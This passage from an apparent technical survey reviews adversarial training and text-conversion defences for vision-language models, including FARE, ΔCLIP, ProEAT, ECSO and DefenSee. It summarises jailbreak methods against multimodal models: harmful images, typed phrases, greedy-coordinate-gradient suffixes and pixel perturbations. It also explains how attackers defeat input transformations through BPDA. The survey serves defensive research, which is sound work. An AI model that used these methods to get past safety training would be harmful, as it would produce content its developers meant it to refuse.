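Schlarmann and colleagues ran ten PGD steps per update and made two passes over ImageNet. They trained one version of each encoder with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and another with 4/255. The superscript in names such as FARE² and FARE⁴ is the numerator of the budget.

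The "worst" perturbation depends on the loss that PGD maximizes. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) attacked 10,000 ImageNet pictures using different losses. They then measured the cosine similarity, in CLIP's embedding space, between each attacked picture and its clean version, its class name and a detailed caption.

| Loss that PGD climbs | Clean picture | Class name | Caption |
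|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| TeCoA | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| FARE | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| FARE plus captions | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

TeCoA's perturbations mainly hide the class name and leave more of the caption's content in place, so a model trained on them learns less about preserving a picture's other details. Waseda and colleagues therefore train with the combined loss in the last row. Their encoder averaged 51.6% accuracy on clean images from 16 other classification datasets, compared with 50.3% for FARE and 43.3% for TeCoA, and they report that it had the best accuracy under attack on 12 of the 16. A model that writes captions may behave differently than these classification results suggest.

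Sim-CLIP (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) is closely related to FARE. It passes a clean picture and its perturbed version through two copies of the encoder and trains the copies to produce similar embeddings.

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, also change only the image encoder, but they run a whole vision-language model during training. They adapt direct preference optimisation, a technique that teaches a language model to favour one of two responses. The model first describes the clean image, which gives a preferred response y⁺, and then the perturbed image, which gives a rejected response y⁻. The main loss is

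−log S( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x + δ) / π₀(y⁻ | x + δ) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, β is a constant and S is the sigmoid function, S(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the good description of the clean image and less likely to give the misled description of the perturbed one. Nothing in it rewards a correct description of the perturbed image, so Liu and colleagues add a second term that does. The model's own description serves as the correct answer throughout. This saves the cost of labelling, but any mistake in the description becomes part of what the encoder learns. To save computation, they train the encoder with a language model of only 450 million parameters and then move it to larger systems.

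### Adversarial training from the start of pretraining

FARE, Sim-CLIP and AdPO all start with an encoder trained on clean images. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a new CLIP model, ΔCLIP (Delta-CLIP), on adversarial images from the beginning. PGD alters every image in a batch to make it match a wrong caption, and the model then learns to match the altered images with their own captions, as in CLIP's usual training. The loss resembles TeCoA's but uses the batch's captions instead of ImageNet's class names, so the robustness training covers whatever the captions mention.

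The text encoder had already learned from clean data and stayed frozen. Most of the training used small images and only two PGD steps, which kept the cost down:

| Stage | Image size | PGD steps | Budget | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

Wang, Xie and colleagues built a LLaVA model on this encoder. They also made two versions with adversarial instruction tuning, in which PGD perturbs the images while the model learns to answer questions about them. The next table compares these models with LLaVA models built on ordinary CLIP and on FARE⁴. COCO is a captioning dataset, scored by CIDEr multiplied by 100. VQAv2 is a dataset of questions about images, scored by accuracy. The attack budget was 8/255.

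| LLaVA model | COCO: clean → attacked | VQAv2: clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.7 → 2.6 | 71.5 → 0.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 106.8 → 30.4 | 66.4 → 20.7 |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 → 76.4 | 74.8 → 41.1 |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial tuning at 4/255 | 116.6 → 79.8 | 73.8 → 43.9 |
| ΔCLIP, adversarial tuning at 8/255 | 108.6 → 81.3 | 69.5 → 52.4 |

The comparison favours ΔCLIP for reasons besides adversarial pretraining. Its encoder is larger than the other two, and it learned from a different collection of images with partly machine-written captions. The last three rows share an encoder, so they give a better estimate of the effect of instruction tuning. At a budget of 8/255, instruction tuning raised accuracy on VQAv2 under attack by 11.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.3. On COCO, it raised the score under attack by 4.9 points and lowered the score on clean images by 11.5.

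Wang, Xie and colleagues also tried adversarial instruction tuning on a LLaVA model with ordinary CLIP. They report that the model "completely crashed".

### Training the later layers

A developer can also leave the image encoder alone and train the parts behind it. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, describe ProEAT, which starts with the projection layer. This layer has few parameters compared with the rest of the model, so training it is cheap. If F(x) is the projected image, PGD looks for the perturbation that moves F(x + δ) furthest from F(x), and training then minimises

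‖ F(x + δ) − F(x) ‖₂²

Unlike FARE's loss, this one has no frozen reference. A projection layer that turned every image into the same vector would reach a loss of zero but give the language model no information about the image. Training therefore also needs a loss that rewards correct answers about clean images.

ProEAT adds that loss when it trains the projection layer and the language model together, and it attacks the text as well as the image. For each of 520 harmful questions, it searches for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. It perturbs an image to make a harmful answer more likely, and it uses greedy coordinate gradient, a method that swaps tokens a few at a time, to find a string of tokens to append to the question. The model then learns to refuse the attacked question and to answer ordinary ones as before. ProEAT sets the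 weights of the two losses from their running averages, so the larger loss counts more.

Joint training cut LLaVA's average attack success rate across five kinds of jailbreak from 45% to 5%. Training only the projection layer cut the rate from 36% to 4% for harmful instructions typed into an image, and from 32% to 16% for pictures related to a harmful request. After joint training these rates were 18% and 0%, so typed instructions succeeded more often than after training the projection layer alone. Joint training helped mostly against the three text attacks, where the encoder from *Robust CLIP* had made almost no difference.

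Lu and colleagues tested with a fixed collection of jailbreaks, none of them optimised against the trained model, so these figures don't measure resistance to a pixel attack. Much of the improvement could come from learning to refuse, since fine-tuning on VLGuard, which contains no adversarial perturbations, brought LLaVA's average rate down to 11%. The models lost little usefulness. Accuracy on a set of ordinary questions rose from 54.5% to 57.7% for LLaVA and fell by 0.7 and 3.5 points for two other models.

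In 2020, Gan and colleagues introduced VILLA, an older method that adds adversarial perturbations to the embeddings of image regions and words instead of to pixels and tokens. This avoids the problem that text is discrete, but there may be no real image or sentence that would produce the perturbed embedding. Gan and colleagues mainly wanted better scores on clean data.

### A retest of the encoders

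In 2024, FARE looked like a large improvement. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 using their encoders, with a budget of 4/255. Averaged over two captioning datasets, ordinary CLIP's score fell from 96.5 on clean images to 2.1 under attack, while FARE⁴'s fell from 82.0 to 31.9 and TeCoA⁴'s from 68.5 to 27.4. On two question-answering datasets, average accuracy under attack was 0% for ordinary CLIP, 20.7% for FARE⁴ and 20.5% for TeCoA⁴. FARE⁴'s main advantage over TeCoA⁴ on these datasets was on clean images, where it scored 48.0% against 42.0%.

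Malik and colleagues repeated the experiment in June 2026 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and more encoders. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B separately for each encoder, in its usual two stages. The first stage trains the projection layer on captioned images. The second, instruction tuning, trains both the projection layer and the language model on questions and answers, using LoRA for the language model. They tested the models on 500 random images from each of six datasets, two for captioning and four for question answering.

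The attack is a version of PGD that adjusts its step sizes automatically. It runs for 100 iterations and tries several correct answers as the text to steer the model away from. It then sets aside the images on which it has succeeded and attacks the rest again with more precise arithmetic. Malik and colleagues call this an ensemble attack. Schlarmann and colleagues had used a very similar procedure, so the main change is the larger budget.

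All scores in the table are averages over the captioning datasets or the question-answering datasets, and "attacked" refers to the ensemble attack at 8/255.

| Image encoder | Captions: clean → attacked | Questions: clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 → 1.1 | 54.5 → 0 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 85.6 → 11.2 | 46.4 → 13.1 |
| FARE⁴ | 87.6 → 13.0 | 48.5 → 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 → 7.3 | 36.6 → 10.1 |
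| AdvXL-G | 85.7 → 34.4 | 45.8 → 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 → 41.6 | 51.9 → 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L, like ΔCLIP, learned from adversarial images and captions throughout its pretraining. It scored about 28 points higher than FARE⁴ on attacked captions and almost 12 points higher on attacked questions, and it also did better on clean images. Model size can't explain its lead, because it has the same architecture as the ordinary CLIP and FARE⁴ encoders in this test, and all three take images of 336 × 336 pixels. Malik and colleagues also retested AdPO, which beat FARE⁴ but remained similarly weak under the ensemble attack.

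A weaker attack would have understated this difference. An attack run once, with one correct answer as its label, left FARE⁴ with 25.9% on questions, about the same as AdvXL-H (25.8%), a smaller version of AdvXL-G. The ensemble attack cut FARE⁴ to 14.2% but AdvXL-H only to 21.3%.

FARE's scores also vary between retests. Wang, Xie and colleagues used the same budget and a similar attack, and their results for FARE⁴ average 23.4 on the same two captioning datasets, well above 13.0. Some of the gap may be because Malik and colleagues had retrained FARE for larger images, which give an attacker 2.25 times as many colour values to change as a 224 × 224 image.

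Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial pretraining has to involve both images and text, and that scale alone is not enough. The first claim has some support. AdvXL-H, which differs from AdvXLCLIP-H in having a final round of adversarial training on ImageNet's labels, has a caption score of 32.9 under attack, compared with 44.2 for AdvXLCLIP-H. The second claim has less support, because the encoders that learned from images and labels alone, such as ViT-B/16, saw only ImageNet, which is far smaller than the web collections used to train AdvXL. A fair test of scale would need an encoder trained on a web-sized set of images without captions.

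One way to choose a robust encoder with little compute is to fit a linear map from its embeddings to ordinary CLIP's, then check whether the mapped embeddings can still classify attacked images by comparison with class names. The AdvXL encoders did well on this check and the encoders trained only on ImageNet did poorly, which matches their order in the full test.

### Adversarial instruction tuning in the retest

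Malik and colleagues then applied the min-max objective to the whole of LLaVA during stage 2, with a training budget of 4/255 and three PGD steps. They kept the image encoder frozen.

| Encoder and tuning | Captions: clean → attacked | Questions: clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP, standard | 100.3 → 1.1 | 54.5 → 0 |
| Ordinary CLIP, adversarial | 54.8 → 0.8 | 36.5 → 0.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, standard | 96.1 → 41.6 | 51.9 → 25.9 |
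| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial | 92.1 → 43.5 | 49.4 → 30.2 |

On ordinary CLIP, adversarial tuning nearly halved the clean caption score and left robustness at practically zero. The standard model already scored almost nothing under the ensemble attack, so we can't tell from those results whether tuning reduced robustness. Under the weaker attack, tuning lowered the caption score from 5.1 to 1.8 and the question-answering score from 12.5% to 5.9%.

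A likely reason is that the later layers receive almost no usable information about the image. An attack on ordinary CLIP changes the image's features so much that their cosine similarity to the clean features is only 0.53. Since the encoder is frozen, training can lower the language model's loss mainly by making it rely less on the image and more on the question. With AdvXLCLIP-L and adversarial tuning, the similarity is about 0.95, so the features of a perturbed image still carry most of its content. Freezing may not be the whole explanation, however, because the tuning method of Wang, Xie and colleagues lets the encoder change, and their model with ordinary CLIP also crashed. FARE avoids the problem by training the encoder to match a fixed target for every image instead of training it through the language model.

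On AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial tuning raised the captioning score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and the question-answering score under attack from 25.9 to 30.2. Scores on clean images fell by 4.0 and 2.4 points, respectively. The tuned model therefore has the higher average captioning score only if more than 68% of images carry an attack of this strength, and the higher average question-answering score only if more than 36% do. A developer might still accept the loss at a much lower attack rate if a wrong answer under attack does far more harm than a slightly worse answer on a clean image.

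The ratio for captions overstates the benefit. Retained performance rises from 0.43 to 0.47 when each model is measured against its own clean score, but only from 0.41 to 0.43 when both are measured against ordinary CLIP's clean score of 100.3.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain the gain on question answering. Average accuracy near 30% across four datasets of 500 images each has a standard error of about one point, and the score under attack rose on all six datasets, including those for captioning. On VQAv2, adversarial tuning added 2.6 points at a test budget of 2/255, 3.2 at 4/255 and 5.2 at 8/255, so the benefit continued beyond the training budget.

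Malik and colleagues tried adding adversarial training to stage 1 as well as stage 2. This gave 42.0 on attacked captions and 30.7 on attacked questions, hardly different from stage 2 alone. The number of PGD steps also made little difference. One step gave 42.1 and 27.3, three gave 43.5 and 30.2, and five gave 42.7 and 29.8. (The paper's text labels these as scores on COCO and VQAv2, but the three-step figures are its task averages.) Five steps were no better than three, even though a longer search should find more harmful perturbations.

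Training the encoder during stage 2 had the largest effect, lowering the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, while clean performance rose slightly. The model without adversarial tuning scored 41.6 under attack. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend freezing a robust encoder. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained their encoder during adversarial tuning and their model still became more robust, but they set the encoder's learning rate to a twentieth of that for the other layers. A robust encoder may stay robust only if the adjustments are small.

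Robust encoders can also make a model report objects that are not in the picture. Malik and colleagues tested this on clean images with POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is present. Ordinary CLIP had an F1 score of 86.4, FARE⁴ 77.1 and Sim-CLIP⁴ 74.3. AdvXLCLIP-L scored 83.4 with standard tuning and 84.8 with adversarial tuning, so adversarial tuning recovered some of the F1 score lost with the robust encoder.

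## How does converting inputs to text work as a defence?

With text conversion, the model that produces the answer receives only text. A developer needs no adversarial training examples and can add the conversion step before a model that someone else trained.

### The pipeline

Take an insurance claim that consists of a photo of a damaged car, a voice message, a row from a customer database and a typed note. A text-conversion system could handle it like this:

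1. A captioning model describes the photo, for example as "a silver car with a dented rear door".
2. A speech recogniser transcribes the voice message.
3. A template turns the database row into sentences, such as "The policy type is comprehensive. The age of the car is 6."
4. The typed note stays as it is.
5. The system joins the four texts, sometimes after a language model has rewritten or summarised them.
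6. A language model answers the question from the joined text.

A converter cₘ turns the input from each modality m into text, so the language model receives T(x) = [c₁(x₁), c₂(x₂), …]. An image's pixels can influence the model's answer only through the words of the caption.

Supporters of this approach offer three reasons why it should help:

- A small change to the pixels may leave the caption as it was.
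- Any set of modalities becomes one format, so a claim without a photo is only a shorter text.
- Language models receive most of their safety training on text, so they may refuse a harmful request in writing even if they would carry it out when it arrives in a picture.

### Does the caption stay the same?

A captioning model builds its caption one token at a time. At each position it scores every possible token and, if it doesn't sample at random, picks the highest. Suppose "car" scores 2.0 and the runner-up, "van", scores 1.2. The caption keeps "car" as long as the disturbance to the image shifts the difference between the two scores by less than 0.8. If this holds at every position, the caption doesn't change and the language model receives the same input: T(x + δ) = T(x). The disturbance then has no effect on the language model's answer. A model that processes the image directly can't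 eliminate the disturbance in this way.

Conversion works well against mild random noise, which typically shifts the converter's word scores very little. But an attacker can search for the perturbation that shifts them most, and a single changed word also affects the words after it. LLaVA's captions are poor protection against such an attacker, because the attack by Schlarmann and colleagues brought the model's captioning score close to zero.

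Gou and colleagues gave MiniGPT-4 a request for hate speech against humans, together with an image that other researchers had optimised to draw out harmful text. The model's caption was a tirade against the human race instead of a description of the image. The captioning prompt included the user's request, which may have contributed. The model still refused to answer once it had only the text, so its safety training made up for the failed caption, though one example cannot show how often that happens.

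### One format for all modalities

Tsai, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Text-centric Alignment for Multi-Modality Supervised Learning*, put the single-format argument to the test with a system called TAMML. It is meant for modality mismatch between training and use, and it works in five stages:

1. **Conversion.** GPT-4-Vision, a vision-language model from OpenAI, describes the images. A template writes out tables as "The column name is value", and text by people stays unchanged.
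2. **Style translation.** When the system is in use, a language model rewrites the new text in the style of the training text, guided by a few training examples. If the training data were tables, a patient's spoken complaint of bloating would become "Symptom is Bloating".
3. **Summarising.** A language model merges the texts into one summary in a common style and removes repetition.
4. **Reasoning.** In parallel, a language model makes its own prediction and explains it, drawing on general knowledge.
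5. **Prediction.** The summary and the reasoning go to a Longformer, a transformer for long texts, and a small network turns its output into a label or a number. The developer trains this final stage on the converted training data.

The spoken complaint is only an illustration, because the experiments covered images, tables and text but no audio. They used three datasets: PetFinder, Airbnb listings (to predict price) and adverts from the classifieds site Avito (to predict the chance of a sale). In each of 12 combinations, the training and test modalities did not overlap. For example, the system learned from text and tables, then predicted from photos.

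Tsai and colleagues compared TAMML with three methods that work on embeddings: SDEdit, DDRM and Idinvert. Each uses a generative model to turn the embedding of an unfamiliar modality into one that resembles the training embeddings. The table gives averages over the 12 combinations. The TAMML column shows the range across five language models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-3.5.

| Dataset | SDEdit | DDRM | Idinvert | TAMML |
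|---|---|---|---|---|
| PetFinder, accuracy (higher is better) | 0.289 | 0.279 | 0.282 | 0.310 to 0.355 |
| Airbnb, squared error (lower is better) | 0.822 | 0.693 | 0.745 | 0.375 to 0.451 |

On Avito, TAMML's error was between 0.041 and 0.050 in every combination, while the other methods' errors were all above 0.10. Tsai and colleagues report that TAMML cut the error on Airbnb by about 54%, but that figure compares TAMML with its best language model to SDEdit, the weakest of the three alternatives on this dataset. The reduction is 46% compared with DDRM.

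Converting inputs to text didn't produce these results by itself. Tsai and colleagues added the stages one at a time on PetFinder, using GPT-3.5. The last two columns of the next table show their average results for systems trained only on tabular data and for all the others.

| System | All 12 combinations | Trained only on tables (3) | Other training data (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDEdit | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.288 |
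| Conversion only | 0.277 | 0.194 | 0.304 |
| With summarising | 0.321 | 0.343 | 0.313 |
| With reasoning | 0.334 | 0.340 | 0.332 |
| With style translation | 0.355 | 0.363 | 0.352 |

Plain conversion did worse than SDEdit on average, entirely because of the systems trained on tables. Those systems had learned from rigid template sentences and then received ordinary prose. Both are text, but for the Longformer the difference in style was apparently almost as large as a difference in modality. Summarising puts both into a similar style, and about 84% of its total gain came from the three combinations that involve training on tables. The argument for a single format therefore holds only if the system also makes the style uniform.

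The later stages also draw on the language model's own knowledge. In the reasoning stage, the language model predicts the answer itself, an advantage that SDEdit and the others don't have. A comparison without any mismatch suggests that TAMML is simply a stronger predictor. With Mixtral 8x7B as the language model and all three modalities present in training and testing, TAMML's accuracy on PetFinder was 0.395 and SDEdit's was 0.334. This 6.1-point lead is larger than TAMML's 3.7-point lead under mismatch with the same language model (0.326 against 0.289). Under mismatch, TAMML retained 83% of its complete-data accuracy and SDEdit retained 87%, although TAMML was more accurate in both conditions.

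Tsai and colleagues ran a fairer test of the format by using the same vision-language model, either Flamingo or Kosmos-2, to produce both captions and embeddings. They trained one predictor on image captions and another on image embeddings, then tested both on text, tables or the two together. On PetFinder, accuracy fell by 0.07 to 0.12 with captions and by 0.10 to 0.21 with embeddings, and the drop was smaller with captions in all six comparisons. This is better evidence for the single-format argument than the larger differences in the main results, because neither predictor has a stronger image model.

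The choice of captioning model made little difference. Average accuracy on PetFinder was 0.293 with Flamingo, 0.299 with Kosmos-2, 0.303 with BLIP-2 and 0.307 with GPT-4. Flamingo's score is barely above SDEdit's 0.289, so a developer with a small captioning model can't count on a large improvement over SDEdit.

Tsai later extended the framework to noisy and missing inputs in the 2025 dissertation. This version also converts waveforms to text, and a frozen language model can make the final prediction.

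### Safety training and the missing image

The argument from safety training has the most direct support. Gou and colleagues used VLSafe, a dataset of 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with an innocent image that isn't needed to answer it. For example, a question about how to derail a train comes with a photo of a train in the countryside. Four of five vision-language models gave harmless responses only about 20% of the time with the images, but all five did so almost 100% of the time without them.

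The questions were the same in both conditions, so the presence of an image was enough to weaken the refusals. Gou and colleagues suggest that image embeddings move the language model's input away from the text on which it learned to refuse, which would be a distribution shift inside the model.

Their defence, ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), tries to restore the text-only behaviour. With f for the vision-language model, x for the image and p for the user's question, it works as follows:

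1. **Answer.** The model responds as usual: y₁ = f(x, p).
2. **Self-check.** The model receives its own response and has to say whether it is harmful. If it answers no, the user gets y₁ and the process ends.
3. **Caption.** If it answers yes, the model describes the image with the question in view: c = f(x, caption prompt with p).
4. **Second answer.** The model answers again from the caption and the question, without the image: y₂ = f(no image, c and p).

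The question guides the caption because a general description could leave out the relevant detail. In one example, a user asks about a picture of two elephants. The guided caption gives the positions needed to answer the question, but the general caption doesn't.

Gou and colleagues tested ECSO on MM-SafetyBench, where the question is usually innocent and the image contains the harmful content. Each image is a generated picture, a typed phrase, or both, with the phrase under the picture. The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses that were harmless, averaged over eight categories such as fraud and malware.

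| Image | Without ECSO | With ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 85.0 | 95.4 |
| Typed phrase | 48.1 | 90.3 |
| Picture with phrase | 48.8 | 86.4 |

Gou and colleagues report average scores without ECSO of 31.7 for typed phrases and 32.1 for pictures with phrases. These averages appear to be errors, because the category scores average 48.1 and 48.8, and only those values fit the reported gains of 42.2 and 37.6 points. With ECSO, four other models improved from between 44% and 54% to between 79% and 85% on pictures with phrases.

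### How much of ECSO's effect comes from the conversion?

When Gou and colleagues typed the harmful requests as ordinary questions with no image, LLaVA was harmless 81.9% of the time, less often than with ECSO on any type of image. For malware requests, the rate was 47.7% with text alone and at least 84.1% with ECSO. The conversion therefore probably does more than restore the language model's own safety.

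Gou and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompt for the second answer, which tells the model to respond in a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL way". This wording is a confound because it could make the model safer even with the image still present. They report that, in a separate test, the instruction alone helped but did not solve the problem.

Having two attempts could also explain much of the difference. On typed phrases, 48.1% of first answers are harmless. Suppose the self-check catches 95% of the rest, and 81.9% of the second answers are harmless, the same rate as for text-only questions. The total would be 48.1 + 51.9 × 0.95 × 0.819 ≈ 88.5%, close to the 90.3% that ECSO reached. This estimate assumes, probably too optimistically, that requests with a harmful first answer are no more likely than others to get a harmful second one.

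To isolate the effect of removing the image, Gou and colleagues kept the caption but put the image back for the second answer. LLaVA's harmless rate on VLSafe fell from 91.8% to 85.6%. Removing the image therefore has an effect of its own, and they report a larger effect on MM-SafetyBench, where the image contains the harmful content.

ECSO raised the harmless rate on VLSafe by 71.3 points, from 20.5% to 91.8%. With the image still in place, the rate was 85.6%, which preserves 65.1 of those points. The self-check, caption, instruction and second attempt can therefore together produce most of the gain without removing the image. Removing the image can also produce most of it without those steps, since the rates for text-only questions were near-perfect. Because the two effects overlap, subtracting one from the total doesn't give the size of the other.

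A simpler system would refuse whenever the self-check flags harm. It would be at least as harmless as ECSO, because harmful answers would reach the user only when the check missed them. Gou and colleagues compared the two systems on ordinary questions. On MM-Vet, LLaVA scored 30.6 with ECSO and 30.0 with refusals. On MMBench, it scored 64.18 with ECSO and 63.83 with refusals. In practice, the conversion mainly helps ECSO answer ordinary questions that the self-check has wrongly flagged.

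Such false alarms are rare. LLaVA flagged 0.46% of its answers on MM-Vet and 1.23% on MMBench, and the highest rate among the five models was 4.59%. This is why ECSO's scores on ordinary benchmarks were almost unchanged, so those scores are weak evidence of how well a caption can replace an image.

Safety depends heavily on the self-check. Gou and colleagues tested it on 500 safe responses from LLaVA's general training data and 500 unsafe ones from the two safety datasets. The five models judged between 86.9% and 96.6% of the responses correctly. They could often have told safe from unsafe by topic alone, so accuracy may be lower on borderline requests.

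They also asked the models to judge the request before answering it. LLaVA was right 75.6% of the time with the image and 82.6% with a caption. Captions improved accuracy for four of the five models. This test lacks the confounding instruction, and its results support the argument from safety training, though the gain is modest.

### Where ECSO has no effect

Converting inputs to text can't supply safety training that the language model lacks. Gou and colleagues left five MM-SafetyBench categories, including legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, out of their main results because the models did badly on them even without images. To count as harmless, a response on these topics had to include a disclaimer or avoid political opinions. Qwen-VL-Chat met this standard in only 10.6% of its text-only answers. On pictures with phrases, ECSO raised the model's rate of harmless answers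 from 6.6% to 8.1%.

Multimodal training can also erode what the language model had learned. For four of the five systems, Gou and colleagues replaced the language model in the last step with the version from before multimodal training. The harmless rate rose in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 7.4 points, but most gains were below two points. Using this replacement would also require a developer to keep two language models in memory.

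ECSO converts an image only after the self-check has flagged a harmful answer, so it doesn't correct answers that are wrong but harmless. If grain in a photo leads the model to count three parcels instead of four, the self-check flags nothing and the user gets the wrong number. When the seller's altered photo passes off a banned item as a toy, the model's description of a toy is also harmless, so the model never writes a caption. ECSO's results don't show that text conversion protects accuracy under noise or pixel attacks.

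### Converting before the first answer

A later system, *DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025), converts the image to text before the model answers. It first uses CLIP embeddings to compare each request with small sets of harmful and ordinary examples. If the request is close to a harmful example or far from all the ordinary ones, it prepares several views of the image. One isolates the foreground, and others show the areas that get the most and the least attention from an image model. OpenAI's GPT-4o describes these views, and BLIP-2 extracts any writing. The protected model then receives the descriptions, the extracted words and the user's question, with an instruction to print a fixed refusal if the request could lead to harm.

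Wang and colleagues tested DefenSee on all 13 categories of MM-SafetyBench. They also reran ECSO and AdaShield-S, an earlier defence that adds a fixed warning to the prompt without converting any inputs. They measured attack success by averaging the results of a search for refusal phrases and GPT-4o's verdicts. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the three types of image, and the percentage of ordinary MM-Vet questions that each defence refused.

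| Defence | MiniGPT-4: attacks, refusals | LLaVA: attacks, refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3, not reported | 40.7, not reported |
| ECSO | 43.0, 3.9 | 35.1, 3.2 |
| AdaShield-S | 10.3, 19.0 | 0.5, 30.3 |
| DefenSee | 1.4, 12.2 | 0.1, 13.8 |

ECSO did much worse here than in its original tests. The five additional categories explain only part of this, since ECSO lowered MiniGPT-4's attack success rate only from 47.7% to 39.4% on typed phrases in the original eight categories. The original benchmark results did not include MiniGPT-4, which may be poor at checking its own answers. The scoring method, a search for refusal phrases, also puts ECSO at a disadvantage. It counts a harmless answer as a successful attack if the answer lacks such a phrase, and DefenSee's prompt supplies one word for word.

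AdaShield-S is the more useful comparison for judging the conversion. On LLaVA, its warning in the prompt cut successful attacks to 0.5%, so conversion could add almost nothing. DefenSee's advantage on LLaVA is that it refused less than half as many ordinary questions, though its initial comparison with known examples may account for some of that. On MiniGPT-4, DefenSee did better on both measures.

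Preparing the image seems to matter less than the rest of the system. When Wang and colleagues removed one of the three image modules at a time, the attack success rate on pictures with phrases rose from 1.79% to at most 2.26%. Without the module that extracts text, the rate was 1.90%, probably because GPT-4o can read the phrase in the picture itself. They didn't remove GPT-4o's descriptions while keeping the instruction, a test that would have shown how much the conversion contributed. They also tested only visible content and left pixel perturbations to future work.

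## How does text conversion differ from other input transformations?

ECSO and DefenSee give the model text instead of the image. Most other input transformations return an image, which the same model can process as before. An attacker has to get past the transformation either way, but the method depends on whether the transformation outputs text or an image.

### Transformations that return an image

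JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. If the step is 10, a perturbation that moves a strength from 37 to 42 disappears, because both values round to 40. A perturbation that moves a strength from 44 to 46 grows from 2 to 10, because 44 rounds to 40 and 46 rounds to 50. A picture has many thousands of these strengths, and an attacker only needs to push some of them across a rounding threshold.

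Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. If a perturbation raises one pixel and lowers the next, the changes largely cancel, but a perturbation that varies slowly across the picture mostly remains.

Random resizing relies on the attacker not knowing where each pixel will end up. Xie and colleagues' version scales a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and places it at a random position in a black 331 × 331 frame, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position.

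Added noise is a less obvious choice because it doesn't cancel the perturbation. Noise with σ = 0.1 typically changes a colour value about six times as much as a perturbation of 4/255 does. But the perturbation can move a 224 × 224 colour image 6.1 units in one direction, and the noise moves it only about 0.1 units along that direction, so almost all of the perturbation remains. Noise can help only if the attack stops working when the surrounding pixel values change.

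Diffusion purification adds noise and then removes it. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to turn noisy pictures into clean ones in many small steps. The method first mixes the input with standard normal noise z,

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

and then runs the denoising steps on x′. The denoiser fills in what a natural photograph would probably look like, which leaves out most adversarial patterns. A smaller a removes more of the perturbation but also more of the picture, and the model has to invent the missing detail. It could change a number plate this way. Nie and colleagues proposed the method in 2022, and DiffPure-VLM puts it in front of the models fine-tuned on Robust-VLGuard.

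Stronger transformations damage clean pictures more. Malik and colleagues measured how much performance LLaVA with ordinary CLIP loses between the mildest and most severe of five levels of damage. On COCO captions, the score fell by 11% for JPEG compression, 27% for defocus blur and 34% for Gaussian noise. On VQAv2, it fell by 10%, 15% and 19%. They applied these changes as corruptions, not defences, and the figures exclude any performance already lost at the mildest level.

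The next table compares these methods with text conversion.

| Transformation | What the model receives | Can gradients pass through? | Random? | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | The picture without its finest detail | No, because of the rounding | No | None |
| Blurring | A smoother picture | Yes | No | None |
| Random resizing | The picture at another size and position | Yes, but they vary from run to run | Yes | It must accept the new size |
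| Added noise | The picture with grain | Yes | Yes | None, though noise training can help |
| Diffusion purification | A plausible picture close to the original | In principle, through many steps | Usually | None |
| Text conversion | The words of a description | Up to the word probabilities, but not through the choice of words | Only if the converter samples its words | It must accept text |

Text conversion passes on far less information than other input transformations. A 224 × 224 colour image takes up about 1.2 million bits before compression, while a caption of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 holds at most 300 bits. A blurred or compressed image can still contain patterns that mean nothing to a person but mislead the model. With text conversion, an attacker can influence the language model only through the few words of the caption, but those few words also limit how much useful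 detail the model receives.

The last column matters to a developer with an existing system. A vision-language model can process either a compressed picture or a caption without retraining. A fusion classifier trained on image embeddings can't take a caption, so TAMML trains a new predictor on converted data.

### Hidden gradients

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels. By the chain rule, this is

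∇ₓ L(T(x)) = Jᵀ ∇L(T(x))

where J is the matrix of derivatives of T, and ∇L(T(x)) is the gradient with respect to the transformed picture. If T rounds its input, a tiny change to x almost never changes T(x), so J is zero nearly everywhere. The signed steps of PGD are then zero too, and δ stays where it started. The model appears robust because the attack never got going, while the pictures that would fool it still exist.

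In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits the defenders had set for attacks.

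For steps that an attacker can't differentiate, they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real transformation forwards, but uses a similar, differentiable function when computing the gradient backwards. JPEG compression returns nearly the same picture, so the identity function is similar enough. This amounts to setting J to the identity matrix:

∇ₓ L(T(x)) ≈ ∇L(T(x))

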